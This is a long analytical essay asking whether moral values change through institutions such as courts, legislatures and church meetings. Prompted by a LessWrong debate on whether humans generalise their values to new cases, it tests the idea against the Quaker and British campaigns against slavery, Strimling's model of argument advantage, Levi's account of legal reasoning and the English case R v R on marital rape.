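# Do human moral values change through institutions? Courts, generations and the settling of moral disputes

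## The claim and what would count as evidence

Moral values, such as equality, honesty and mercy, are the standards by which a person or a society judges conduct right or wrong. People mostly disagree about what these values require, and seldom about whether to have them. The disagreements get worse when people face something nobody had in mind when they learned the value, such as a new technology or a demand for equal treatment from people whom earlier generations had left out. Over decades and centuries, societies arrive at new answers. Slavery, for example, was lawful in much of the world for most of recorded history, but no government defends it today. Historians, sociologists and lawyers have long asked how such changes happen. People who work on artificial intelligence have recently taken up the question, because those who want a machine to act on human values in unfamiliar situations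 would like to know how humans do it.

One answer is that values change mainly through institutions, meaning organised, lasting ways of making or applying shared rules, such as courts, legislatures, churches and schools. On this view, when a new kind of situation arises, an institution settles what a value means there and everyone else adjusts, rather than each person working it out alone.

### Pressman's argument and the replies to it

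John David Pressman, who writes about machine learning, stated the first half of this view bluntly in a 2025 comment on LessWrong, a forum mostly about reasoning and the risks of AI. He wrote that "humans don't natively generalize their values out of distribution", and gave this as an example of the things he found obvious but could not get others to accept. He was commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a round-up of responses to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superhuman AI. Mowshowitz had criticised Pressman's review of the book, and Pressman was defending himself.

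In machine learning, a case is "out of distribution" when it is unlike the examples a model learned from. Pressman used a strict version, under which a thing is out of distribution if the model cannot respond to it properly until someone updates the model. It still counts as out of distribution if the update succeeds, because the model failed before the update.

Pressman then applied this to people. He argued that humans constantly meet new things that their existing values imply they should like, but react badly until they get used to them. He reasoned that something in the mind had to change before the value covered the new case, and that "adding a value" may describe this change better than "generalising" one. If people needed such a change to accept the phonograph and rock music, their values do not generalise far on their own. In that case, he would not trust a copy of a human mind,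 running on a computer, to judge the very strange decisions that a superhuman planner would face.

He gave two more reasons. The first was that people apply a moral argument to their own group but not to neighboring groups, even when later followers of the same ideology do so easily. His example was the American founders, who claimed rights for free white colonists and kept slaves. The second was a reply to the objection that moral progress plainly happens. He answered that it usually happens across a society through generational turnover, rather than through individuals revising their views late in life.

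A companion comment on LessWrong adds courts to this account. According to the comment, institutions resolve uncertainty about what a value means. In the proposed sequence, a new situation leads to a dispute, a judge rules, people update on the ruling, new social norms form, and the next dispute starts from those norms.

The telephone is a decent example. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and its eighteenth-century drafters had houses and papers in mind. In 1928, in *Olmstead v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that agents who listened in on phone calls had not carried out a search, because they had not entered anyone's property. In 1967, in *Katz v. United States*, the court abandoned that reasoning and held that agents who bugged a public phone booth had carried out a search. Lawyers have argued later disputes about phone records and tracking devices largely from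 *Katz*. As a history of legal doctrine, this fits the sequence well enough, although the court took 39 years to change its reasoning. The doctrine alone cannot show whether the public's view of privacy followed the judges' view, preceded it or developed independently.

In the most substantial reply in the thread, another commenter attacked the framing. They argued that a human is an online learner rather than a fixed set of weights, and that "out of distribution" barely makes sense for a system that keeps adjusting to experience. On this account, people do not generalise their values *in advance*. They use their whole mind to judge each case when it arrives, and the commenter could not see what else generalising could mean. A third participant took a middle position, arguing that humans are the only valid source for how human values should extend, but that a human in isolation does not determine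 the answer. Mowshowitz thought the sentence was closer to the truth than its negation, but not trivially true.

Part of this disagreement is about words. If every change in a learner counts as a failure to generalise, then anyone who keeps learning fails by definition. The remaining empirical question is what the learner needs, which might be time, exposure, a good argument from a friend, or a ruling. Pressman's evidence bears only weakly on that question, because the phonograph and rock and roll are matters of taste, and people came to accept them without a ruling from anyone. Even the companion comment treats music separately, explaining musical taste by fairly fixed preferences that operate at the edge of what listeners already know. Evidence that individuals generalise badly would not show that institutions generalise for them.

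### Four changes that look alike

The slaveholding founders are a useful test case because people describe them in incompatible ways. The commenter who defended individual generalisation offered two possible explanations. The founders may not have valued freedom for everyone, in which case their values differed from modern ones. Or they may never have seriously considered the freedom of Africans, possibly because of mistaken ideas about race, in which case better information and more thought might have changed their views.

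A planter who cheered the Declaration of Independence and a descendant who condemns slavery could differ in any of three ways. They may hold different values, if the descendant prizes liberty as such and the planter prized it only for men like himself. They may share the value that all men are created equal but disagree about whom the phrase covers. Or they may differ only in a factual belief, such as whether enslaved people could govern themselves. A fourth possibility is compliance without any moral change. The planter's son in 1866 no longer owns anyone because the law forbids it and soldiers are nearby, but he thinks exactly what his father thought.

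Answers to a survey question such as "should this be legal?" may reflect compliance, factual beliefs, values or interpretations of those values, without showing which. Some rough tests can help separate them. Compliance tends to lapse when enforcement does, and it shows up as a gap between what people do and what they say in private. A change in factual belief should follow evidence about the fact in question. Values and interpretations are harder to separate. One sign is how people respond when told that their own principle condemns a practice. If the objection troubles them, the disagreement is probably about how to interpret the principle; if it doesn't, they may not hold the principle. The distinction blurs in practice, because someone who interprets "everyone" in a way that excludes most people is hard to distinguish from someone who doesn't hold the principle at all.

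Rulings complicate this further because they can change what people believe about others. A citizen who hears that the highest court has approved something may conclude that most of the country approves of it too. This kind of belief about what others do or favour is called a perceived norm, and it can change while the citizen's personal attitude, what he or she favours or condemns, stays the same.

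Caputo (2024), drawing on legal theory for the design of AI systems, argues that applying rules to concrete cases lets people converge on what a rule means in practice while still disagreeing about values. If he is right, a society can fully settle what fairness requires of an employer without anyone's values changing. Agreement after a ruling is therefore weak evidence of moral change.

### Courts, precedent and judicial review

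A court is a body of officials that decides disputes between particular parties by applying general rules. Judges can rule only after someone sues or a prosecutor brings a charge, but then they ordinarily have to decide who wins, however hard the question is. That duty, which philosophers don't have, makes a court a plausible way to end doubt.

The rules that judges apply are often too general to decide a case by themselves. "Take reasonable care" does not tell a parent when a child's fever calls for a doctor. In Caputo's account, a democratic authority lays down the general rule, and courts give it specific content by applying it to one case after another. A judge facing a new case looks at how earlier courts treated similar ones, asks whether the differences matter, and gives reasons for the answer. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* treats this process and the training of an AI system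 as versions of one problem: how to use language now to shape decisions that someone or something else will make in an unknown future.

A precedent is an earlier ruling that later courts follow or must explain departing from. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a single decision by a higher court can bind the courts below it. In the civil-law tradition of continental Europe, decisions tend to gain comparable authority only after a long run of similar ones. Even where precedent is strong, courts can overrule it, and judges disagree about when they should. According to the James Wilson Institute's *Precedent and the Conservative Court* (2025), a summary of an essay by Jeremy Rozansky, Justice Clarence Thomas of the US Supreme Court holds that judges must always overrule a precedent that is demonstrably wrong about the Constitution's text. Justice Samuel Alito and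 others also consider how well the earlier court reasoned and how much people have since relied on the result.

Judicial review, in the American sense, is the power of courts to refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the constitution. (British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and lawyers there use the term mainly for checking that officials have acted lawfully.) The power matters here because constitutional decisions are harder to undo than ordinary ones. A legislature can correct a court's misreading of a statute by passing a clearer one, but correcting a misreading of the constitution takes an amendment or a later court that changes its mind.

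None of this shows which way the influence runs. *Three Faces of ORPP*, a law-review article that discusses people convicted of manslaughter for failing to get medical care for a child, describes influence in both directions. According to the article, a community defines its moral self largely through the decisions of its public institutions, including courts, but legal doctrine also expresses the values that society has. A ruling that defines values helps cause them, but if it mainly expresses them, public opinion that matches the ruling afterwards may have matched it beforehand.

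### Four testable parts

The claim combines several smaller claims that could be true or false separately. One is that institutions originate new interpretations. If they do, the first clear statement of a new interpretation should come from a court, legislature, church council or similar body. Evidence against this would be individuals who stated the interpretation, with reasons, before any such body had adopted it, and a court that later adopted it largely unchanged. British antislavery is an obvious case to examine.

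There is a proposed mechanism by which one person could change their moral values without a court or other institution. The essay *Value systematization* describes people replacing a set of existing beliefs with simpler ones that generalise better. It compares this to "grokking", in which a neural network that seems to have stopped improving on its training examples becomes much better at handling new ones after further training. Someone who objects separately to beating dogs and to overworking horses might notice that both bother them because they cause suffering, and then object to the treatment of pigs for the same reason.

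The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in the talk *Alignment is social*, counts structured conversations as institutions, and argues that AI should align with social processes of this kind and not just with an individual user. That broad definition is reasonable for her purpose, but it would make the claim here untestable, because nearly every moral idea passes through a conversation with some structure. The claim can be tested if "institution" has the narrower meaning of an organised and lasting way of making or applying shared rules. It could also be only partly right, if institutions select among moral ideas but don't originate them. The companion comment's reference to "sampling" a ruling fits this possibility, since one can only sample from readings that already exist.

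Another part of the claim is that the public adopts what the institution decides. Unchanged opinion after a ruling would count against this, as would backlash, a shift against the ruling that the ruling itself causes. A rise in support is not enough to support the claim, because support may have been rising at the same rate for years before the ruling. Useful studies measure the same attitudes before and after, preferably also among people the ruling did not reach, and separate personal attitudes from perceived norms and from compliance.

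Pressman also argues that a society's views change mainly through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with different views take their place, and less through intracohort change, as people born in the same years change their minds. If nobody who lives through a given period changes their mind, the society's average shifts by the share of the population replaced, multiplied by the gap between the newcomers' average and that of the people they replaced. Suppose a tenth of adults die over that period, the same number of young people come of age, and support is 40 percentage points higher among the newcomers than it was among the dead. Average support then rises by four points. A rise of 20 points over the same period would mean that many living people had changed their minds, and routinely finding such rises would count against Pressman's claim.

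This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. People whose dislike fades with exposure, or who adjust their views after hearing a ruling, are changing within their own lifetimes. Public adoption and generational turnover can both be the main source of change only if rulings mainly affect the young, who grow up taking the new rule for granted while older people keep their views. That is possible, but it is more specific than either claim alone and needs its own evidence. If it is true, people who were children at the time of the ruling should differ from people only somewhat older by more than the general trend across birth years would predict.

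The remaining part of the claim is that each settlement becomes the basis for the next dispute. Courts with a strong doctrine of precedent mostly work this way by design, so lawyers' briefs prove little. The test is whether campaigners, legislators and ordinary people also argue from the last ruling when a new question comes up. If they go back to scripture or a founding document and reason as though the ruling had never happened, or if the losing side keeps the old question open for decades and eventually wins it, the ruling did not settle much. A record with as many reversals as extensions would show that rulings settle little, but a single reversal would not, since *Katz* displaced *Olmstead* and then became the basis for later disputes itself.

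## Where new moral interpretations come from

The campaign against slavery in Britain and its American colonies is a good test of whether new moral interpretations start in institutions, because minutes, pamphlets, law reports and petitions survive from most of its stages. A church assembly, a court and a legislature all considered slavery between a religious protest in 1688 and an Act of Parliament in 1833.

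### The Quaker dissenters

Quakers, or Friends, are a Protestant group without a conventional clergy. They govern themselves through local monthly meetings and regional yearly meetings. Many early Quakers in Pennsylvania, including the colony's founder, William Penn, owned slaves.

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, sent their monthly meeting a written protest. According to Schlager Group's *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting*, they argued that slavery broke the Golden Rule, amounted to theft, encouraged adultery, split up families and invited revolt. Their readers already accepted the Golden Rule and the commandment against stealing, and the settlers' new claim was that both rules covered Africans.

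Each meeting passed the protest up to the next without acting on it, and the yearly meeting at Burlington put off a decision. Milestone Documents, in an entry with the same title, counts at least fifteen such statements in Britain and its colonies by 1750, nearly all by Quakers. So the interpretation and the reasons for it had circulated for two generations before the Society acted on it.

Benjamin Lay was the least patient of these dissenters. He once stood barefoot in the snow outside a meeting house to show Friends how their underdressed slaves felt. The Society expelled him. According to Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers*, it did so because he had published criticisms of slave-owning Friends, not because it thought he was wrong. Quakers believed such criticism should stay within the Society. The Society thus used its rules to punish him for publicly expressing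 a view it later adopted.

John Woolman, a tailor and shopkeeper from New Jersey, had more success. As a young man he wrote out a bill of sale for an enslaved woman on his employer's orders, and it troubled him. In 1746, aged 26, he travelled 1,840 miles as a minister and drafted an essay against slaveholding. Kaharas recounts in *Some Considerations* that Woolman waited until 1754 to submit it to the Overseers of the Press, the committee that approved Quaker publications, and that it circulated more widely than any earlier antislavery essay by a Quaker. Woolman argued that God had made all nations of one blood, so the duty to treat others as one would wish to be treated applied to Africans too. Two years later, a dying neighbour asked him to write a will leaving a slave to one of the neighbour's children. Woolman politely refused and persuaded the man to free the slave instead.

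Woolman's example counts against Pressman's view that people do not extend their values to unfamiliar cases unaided, because he extended his without a ruling from anyone. It took him several years and a troubling experience with a bill of sale, which fits the reply that people work out what their values require as each case arises.

### The Yearly Meeting decides, 1758 to 1776

Philadelphia Yearly Meeting debated slaveholding in 1758. According to Woolman's account, reproduced in Philadelphia Reflections' *John Woolman Reports on Yearly Meeting, 1758*, several slaveholders asked for a rule against Friends buying slaves in future. Others answered that the meeting would never reach the root of the evil unless it also examined why Friends kept the slaves they already had. As a compromise, the meeting barred Friends who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business and appointed visitors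 to reason with those who still owned them.

The Yearly Meeting later adopted stronger rules. According to the American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery*, it banned buying and selling slaves in 1774 and told owners to free those they held as soon as they could. In 1776 it directed local meetings to disown members who refused.

*Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758*, a commemorative tribute in the Quaker magazine *Friends Journal*, calls the 1758 meeting the first time an organised Christian body condemned slaveowning and took decisive steps to end it. The magazine has an obvious interest in this claim. The tribute credits Woolman's conscience with stirring the whole community, but acknowledges that Friends had been moving hesitantly in this direction for three or four generations.

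The idea plainly came from individual members. The Yearly Meeting added a penalty, so members could no longer agree in principle while keeping their slaves. It is harder to say how many minds the penalty changed. Expelling people who disagree makes a society look more united even if nobody has been persuaded, so Quaker unanimity after 1776 is partly a result of the expulsions.

### What Lord Mansfield decided in 1772

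Charles Stewart brought James Somerset, an enslaved man, to London from America. Somerset left him in 1771, and Stewart had him seized and put on a ship for Jamaica to be sold. Somerset's supporters obtained a writ that required the captain to justify holding him, and the case went to Lord Mansfield, Chief Justice of the Court of King's Bench.

Mansfield did not want to rule on whether anyone could own a person in England. *English Common Law, Slavery and* (Kaufmann, 2008) describes an earlier trial over the kidnapping of another black Londoner, Thomas Lewis, in which Mansfield admitted that no court had formally decided the question. He told Lewis's lawyer that he would rather leave it open, because he feared what would follow if masters lost their property by bringing it to England.

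The moral arguments in Somerset's case came from his lawyers, who had borrowed most of them. In the report of *Somerset v. Stewart*, they examine the standard justifications for slavery, chiefly capture in war and contract. Against the jurists Grotius and Pufendorf, who allowed the enslavement of prisoners, they cite Montesquieu, who allowed at most a temporary servitude for self-preservation. Granville Sharp, a government clerk who had taught himself law, had spent years preparing the legal case against slavery.

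In the text printed in House Divided Project's *1772 Somerset Case*, Mansfield held that slavery was "so odious" that only positive law, meaning law that some authority had expressly made, could support it. He found no English law that allowed what Stewart had done and discharged Somerset. On the usual modern reading, he decided only that a master could not forcibly take a slave out of England. His ruling did not free everyone held as a slave in the country, and it did not apply to slavery in the colonies or the Atlantic trade.

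Mansfield shifted the burden to the slaveholder, which was the court's own contribution, or at least its choice from what counsel had offered. Someone who claimed to own a person in England now had to point to a law that allowed it, whereas previously the enslaved person had needed to find a law that freed him.

Kaufmann notes that people at the time and later took the decision as the emancipation of black slaves in Britain. Lincoln's Inn, the lawyers' society whose library holds manuscript records of the case, says campaigners seized on the judgment although Mansfield tried to stress how narrow it was. One of them, Capel Lofft, published the first printed report. The broad interpretation that people attributed to the court therefore came largely from those who read the judgment.

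There is some evidence that Mansfield was ahead of general opinion. Samuel Estwick, a member of Parliament who wrote in defence of the planters, complained in *Considerations on the Negroe Cause Commonly So Called* that the judgment contradicted received opinion and the general sense of the nation. He had reason to exaggerate, but if he was even partly right, the court was ahead of most of the public, though decades behind the Germantown Quakers. In that case, it is also too simple to describe courts as "ratifying" what society already thinks.

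### Petitions, and the Acts of 1807 and 1833

A national campaign began fifteen years after the judgment, which is a long delay if the ruling was what changed people's minds. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains the timing mostly by the American Revolution and its aftermath. The group that formed in London in 1787, most of whose founders were Quakers, aimed only to persuade the British authorities to abolish the slave trade.

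The abolitionists organised on a scale that no meeting or court had attempted. Thomas Clarkson travelled over 35,000 miles around Britain in the late 1780s and early 1790s, collecting evidence and encouraging petitions. Parliament received about a hundred petitions against the slave trade in 1788. Manchester's had 10,639 signatures, more than a fifth of the town's population, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. Planters, merchants and shipowners also petitioned, according to UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament*.

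In 1791 the House of Commons rejected an abolition bill by 163 votes to 88. The campaigners responded with a much larger effort. *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* (It Wisnae Us) counts 519 petitions in 1792, including 185 from Scotland, where William Dickson had just made a three-month tour. *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (Oldfield, 1998) puts the number of signatures at 400,000, and most of the signers could not vote.

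On 2 April 1792 William Wilberforce moved for the immediate abolition of the slave trade, but the home secretary, Henry Dundas, amended the motion to add the word "gradually" (Mullen 2021, *Henry Dundas*). The Commons passed the amended motion, the House of Lords let it stall, and British ships kept trading slaves for another 15 years. Popular support did not always help the abolitionists, because petition signatures from growing industrial towns could frighten a government already nervous about working people organising (Discovering Bristol).

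The Act of 1807 banned the slave trade but left colonial slavery in place. The main antislavery society of the 1820s still had "gradual abolition" in its name. Pressure for faster abolition came from outside the leadership. Elizabeth Heyrick, for example, a Quaker who could not vote because she was a woman, published a pamphlet calling for immediate abolition in 1824. The thesis *The Mobilisation of British Public Opinion Against the Slave Trade and Slavery* likewise finds that by the 1830s provincial abolitionists had become the defenders of an uncompromising moral position.

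Abolitionists had argued for decades that no one could rightfully own a person. In the 1833 Act, Parliament ended slavery in most British colonies, but it paid the owners £20 million in compensation, as though their property had been legitimate. It also made most of the people it freed work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for several years. These concessions made abolition acceptable to those who stood to lose by it. Parliament enforced the change across an empire, but the principle behind it came from the campaigners.

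Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, study both Acts to learn what leads a government to act. They write for campaigners against animal farming, who would like movements to matter, and starting from a successful movement makes that conclusion more likely. Others explain the timing of Parliament's decisions by naval power, trade or the state of the sugar business, but none of these explanations would change who stated the moral argument first.

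### Anderson on the moral reasoning of the powerful

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in her 2014 Lindley Lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery that this history shows how little good arguments achieve by themselves.

She argues that people who have power over others tend to confuse what they can demand with what they are entitled to, and rarely have to answer to anyone who would correct them. More reflection doesn't help much, because the same bias affects which facts they believe and which principles seem relevant. Contention does help. She uses the term for ways of pressing a claim against others instead of merely stating it, such as petitions, lawsuits, strikes, escapes and revolts. When the people subject to power contend for themselves, the powerful find it harder to think of them as having no claims, and ignoring them has worse consequences for the powerful.

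The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells the story of John Newton, who captained slave ships and later became a clergyman. In its account, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade while he was in it. He looked back on it with horror only once the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it. He lived at the same time as Woolman and had the same Bible.

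Anderson also needs a way to tell moral progress from mere change. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes judging the process that led to a new norm, because judging the outcome would assume we already know which norm is better. If people arrived at the norm by reducing bias, or by what she calls experiments in living, in which they adopt a norm and see how life under it goes, that is a reason to trust it. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she applies this to emancipation and requires that everyone affected be able to help design and interpret the experiment. The former slaves' view of apprenticeship therefore counts, as well as the planters' complaints about sugar output.

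The history of British abolition suggests that excluded people did much to force decisions by contesting slavery. Somerset's escape brought the question of slavery before a judge who had hoped to avoid it. Black writers in London, including Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, published against slavery from the late 1780s. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed the abolition Act within two years.

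Anderson's account does less to explain where the antislavery interpretation came from. The Germantown settlers and Woolman were free white colonists who argued from scripture to other free white colonists. Anderson could answer that slaves' resistance was always in the background, and the Germantown protest did mention revolt. Still, the Yearly Meeting expelled its most contentious critic and followed the milder Woolman.

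Contention can also backfire. The 1791 slave uprising in Saint-Domingue and the revolution in France gave opponents of abolition an argument for delay. Planters also contended, and they had better access to ministers. Her claim holds up best when restricted to cases where contention by the excluded makes the powerful reconsider a question that someone has already raised. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes a case that fits this restricted claim but complicates it. Before the campaign, Protestants mostly treated slavery as a tolerable evil. As activists attacked it, some of the powerful reconsidered, but other Protestants began to defend slavery as a positive ideal.

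### Which opinions spread, with no court involved

Anderson explains why people listen. In a 2019 paper, Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson proposed a theory about which side then wins. They argued that a moral opinion gains ground if people can defend it with arguments about harm and fairness more easily than they can defend its opposite. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that they studied 74 issues using over 40 years of American polls from the General Social Survey, which asks a national sample the same questions every few years. On their account, support for gay rights rose fast because its defenders appeal to fairness while its opponents appeal to authority and purity, and opinion on euthanasia moves slowly because both sides have strong arguments about harm.

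The mechanism requires only conversation. Later versions add arguments from liberty to those from harm and fairness, and assume that almost everyone gives weight to all three. Only some people, whom the researchers call conservatives, also give weight to arguments from loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers call everyone else liberals. An opinion's "argument advantage" is how much the widely accepted arguments favour it over its opposite.

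Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set this out as a model. In each period a person has a chance *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If the two disagree, a conservative switches with probability *s*, whichever side the argument is on. A liberal switches towards the advantaged opinion with probability *s* but away from it with only (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. Let *q* be the share of liberals in the population, *l* and *c* the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *p* the share of everyone who holds it. The changes over one period are then:

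Liberals: *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

Conservatives: *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

Weighting the two groups by size and adding them gives a simple result for the whole population:

Everyone: *dsaql*(1 − *p*)

Suppose half of each group holds the opinion, half the population is liberal, *a* is 0.5 and *ds* is 0.1. In the first period, liberal support rises from 50% to 51.25%, while conservative support stays at 50%. In the second period, conservative support also rises, by about 0.06 of a percentage point, because slightly more of the people conservatives talk to now hold the opinion. Total support keeps rising until everyone agrees, even though no court has ruled and nothing else in the society has changed.

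The theory does not explain how a new moral interpretation first arises. If nobody holds the opinion yet, *l*, *c* and *p* are all zero and the formula predicts no change, so the model applies only after somebody like Woolman has thought of the interpretation.

Predictions based on argument advantage do fairly well. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, measured this advantage by asking people which arguments could justify each side of an issue. They then checked how well it would have forecast 63 American opinions in 2018 from data up to 2010. The typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. However, the forecasts were made after the fact, and the people who gave the ratings may have known which side was winning.

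A forecast they had registered in advance, for 60 opinions in 2021, was less impressive. It was slightly more accurate than assuming no change, and only as accurate as extending past trends. It got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions, or 76% when the researchers left out 14 questions connected with the protests over George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol, but they decided to exclude those questions after seeing the results. The survey had also moved from interviews to the web that year, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%.

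The 2025 study covered 33 issues in 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63 between argument advantage and the rate at which opinion changed. Souza (2020), in *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country*, found the same pattern in Brazil. The clearest exception was equal rights for legal immigrants, which lost support even though fairness arguments favour them. Among the other exceptions in the same data, acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly in the 35 countries with figures, despite the arguments from harm and fairness against it.

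Separate studies support two of the underlying assumptions. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, found that people of different nationalities and politics largely agree about which arguments support which side. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine issues and found evidence that some kinds of argument persuade nearly everyone, while others persuade mainly conservatives.

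None of this rules out a role for courts. Strimling and his co-authors assume that Supreme Court decisions are one-off events whose effects fade, while arguments push steadily in one direction, but their tests do not compare places with and without a ruling. Judges may also respond to the same fairness arguments as everyone else, in which case rulings and opinion would move together with neither causing the other. People also hear those arguments through prominent cases. The results do show that a steady trend in moral opinion, even a worldwide one, is not by itself evidence that institutions produced it.

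The theory has trouble explaining the timing of opposition to slavery. The fairness argument against slavery was as good in 1688 as in 1788, yet for most of that century few people acted on it. Strimling's own qualification helps explain the delay. He told the magazine Nautilus, in *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective*, that good arguments are not enough and that someone has to make sure people are discussing the question. In the model, this means raising *d*, which Clarkson did by travelling 35,000 miles.

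### Who did what

In this history, private individuals stated the new interpretation first, and official bodies adopted it late and in weakened form. The Yearly Meeting imposed its first penalties 70 years after the Germantown protest, and Parliament ended the slave trade 15 years after the mass petitions of 1792. So the strong claim that institutions originate new moral interpretations fails here. Showing that it fails generally would require different cases, since historians remember Woolman because his side won, and there must have been many solitary moralists whose ideas no institution ever took up.

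A weaker version of Pressman's point holds. Woolman worked out what his values implied, but most devout people of his time were closer to Newton, who didn't see the problem until others raised it. Organised movements did most to raise it, by repeating the argument to people who had never considered it and by making officials answer it. These movements were institutions of a sort, with committees, funds and regular correspondence. But they had no power to settle the dispute, and the slave trade was still legal even after 400,000 people had signed petitions against it.

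Official bodies chose which version of the idea would bind people, and when. In 1792, the choice of "gradually" over "immediately" allowed slave ships to keep sailing for another 15 years. The word "gradually" came from a minister in the House of Commons, not from any of the reformers.

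## How a court turns a disputed value into a ruling

Judges have less freedom to compromise than the House of Commons, which could soften abolition by adding one word to a motion. A court hears two parties, each with a lawyer who has picked out the earlier cases that help, and it has to rule for one of them.

### Reasoning by example

In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who later became US attorney general, argued that judges reason from one case to the next in three steps. They see a similarity between the new case and an old one, state a rule that describes the old case, and apply that rule to the new one. Levi thought it a pretence that law is a set of known rules that judges simply apply.

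One example begins in 1852, when New York's highest court held a drug maker liable to a woman who had swallowed belladonna from a jar labelled as dandelion extract. She had not bought it from him, and sellers normally owed a duty only to their own customers. Later judges had to decide whether a scaffold or a coffee urn was enough like mislabelled poison for the same rule to apply. In 1916 the court considered a car with a defective wheel, and held that makers owe a duty of care to foreseeable users of anything that is dangerous if badly made.

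The law changes mostly at the second step. Levi held that an earlier judge's wording does not bind later judges, who can redescribe the old case in broader or narrower terms. Each lawyer offers a description, and the judge picks one or writes another. Levi defended this looseness. He argued that a society could not function if it had to make its rules clear before imposing them, and that arguing over unclear words in court gives the community a part in deciding what those words will mean.

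Lloyd Weinreb's *Legal Reason* (2005) disputes Levi's view that legal reasoning by analogy is logically flawed. Weinreb argues that lawyers reason by analogy as everyone does in daily life, and that this reasoning is valid. If so, judges have no special faculty for extending values to new cases. Woolman also extended a value by analogy when he compared Africans with the neighbours whom scripture told him to love, but other people did not have to act on his comparison, whereas they do have to act on a judge's.

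### Hale's rule and its exceptions

English law on rape within marriage shows the method working for a long time and then failing. Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century chief justice, wrote in a book published posthumously in 1736 that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because in marrying him she had given a consent "which she cannot retract". According to the House of Lords' *R v R* (1991), no earlier English commentator had written anything similar. Textbook writers copied the statement in 1803 and 1822, and no reported case examined it until *R v Clarence* in 1888, when some of the judges objected to it.

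So the rule came from one sentence in a treatise, which lawyers repeated until it counted as law, and not from a court settling a dispute. The opposing view was already in print by 1869, when John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* condemned a husband's power to force himself on his wife.

From 1949, judges made exceptions. The European Court of Human Rights' *C.R. v. the United Kingdom* (1995) lists them, drawing on a paper by the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform in England and Wales.

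| Year | Case | What ended the wife's supposed consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | *R v Clarke* | A court order that she no longer had to live with her husband |
| 1954 | *R v Miller* | An agreement to separate (a remark the judge did not need for his decision); a divorce petition was not enough |
| 1974 | *R v O'Brien* | A decree nisi, the provisional stage of a divorce |
| 1976 | *R v Steele* | An injunction against molesting her, or the husband's promise to the court not to |
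| 1986 | *R v Roberts* | A non-molestation order, even after it had expired |

Levi's steps are easy to see here, since a decree nisi is like a separation order and a promise to a judge is like an injunction. But in every one of these cases the judges assumed that Hale was right about the consent and asked only what had ended it. None of the rulings helped a wife who still lived with her husband. As late as 1987 a judge called the immunity "clear, well-settled and ancient law".

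Parliament had chances to abolish the immunity. In 1976 a member of the Commons withdrew an amendment that would have abolished it, after a minister advised waiting for an expert committee. The committee reported in 1984 and recommended keeping the immunity with one more exception. In 1988 Parliament amended the same Act but did not change the immunity.

### R v R

The wife in *R v R* left her husband in October 1989 and took their son to her parents' house. She told her husband in a letter that she meant to seek a divorce. Three weeks later he broke into the house, tried to rape her and squeezed her neck with both hands. She had no court order and had not yet petitioned for divorce.

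The trial judge, Mr Justice Owen, widened the exceptions to cover the case. He held that a couple could agree to separate without saying so, and that a wife could also end the consent by moving out and making her refusal clear. The husband then pleaded guilty to attempted rape and appealed.

While he waited, three other trial judges faced the same question. One held in November 1990 that no marital exemption existed. The other two upheld the exemption, though both said they regretted the result. They relied on an Act of 1976 that defined rape as "unlawful" intercourse without consent. If "unlawful" meant "outside marriage", Parliament had preserved Hale's rule.

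The Court of Appeal dismissed the husband's appeal in March 1991, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed in October. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Lane said judges had paid lip-service to Hale since 1949 while adding exceptions, and that it was time to examine the proposition itself. In the Lords, Lord Keith compared the case with a Scottish one from 1989, in which the High Court had abandoned the exemption. He treated the word "unlawful" in the statute as surplus, since intercourse without consent is unlawful anyway. That reading is hard to reconcile with how statutes are ordinarily drafted, and the two trial judges who rejected it had a fair point.

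The judges could have decided the case on a narrower ground. Lord Lane said that even if Hale's rule had survived, this husband would have lost, because his wife had left and made it clear that the marriage was over (ObiterJ, 2019, *Notable cases 6 R v R*). A ruling on that ground would have added one more exception to the rule. The court's largest contribution was its choice to cover wives who had not left.

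Lord Keith justified ending the marital rape exemption by saying that marriage had changed since Hale's day. It was now a partnership of equals, he said, and any reasonable person must reject the idea that a wife consents irrevocably to sex. He thought the changes in women's status too familiar to need describing. He was probably right about lawyers, who had already settled the argument before the judges ruled. The Law Commission had provisionally proposed abolition in September 1990, and reported that it could hardly find an authority or commentator who thought Hale's reasoning even remotely supportable.

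In 1994 Parliament removed the word "unlawful" from the definition rather than restoring the immunity, and extended the offence to male victims in the same Act.

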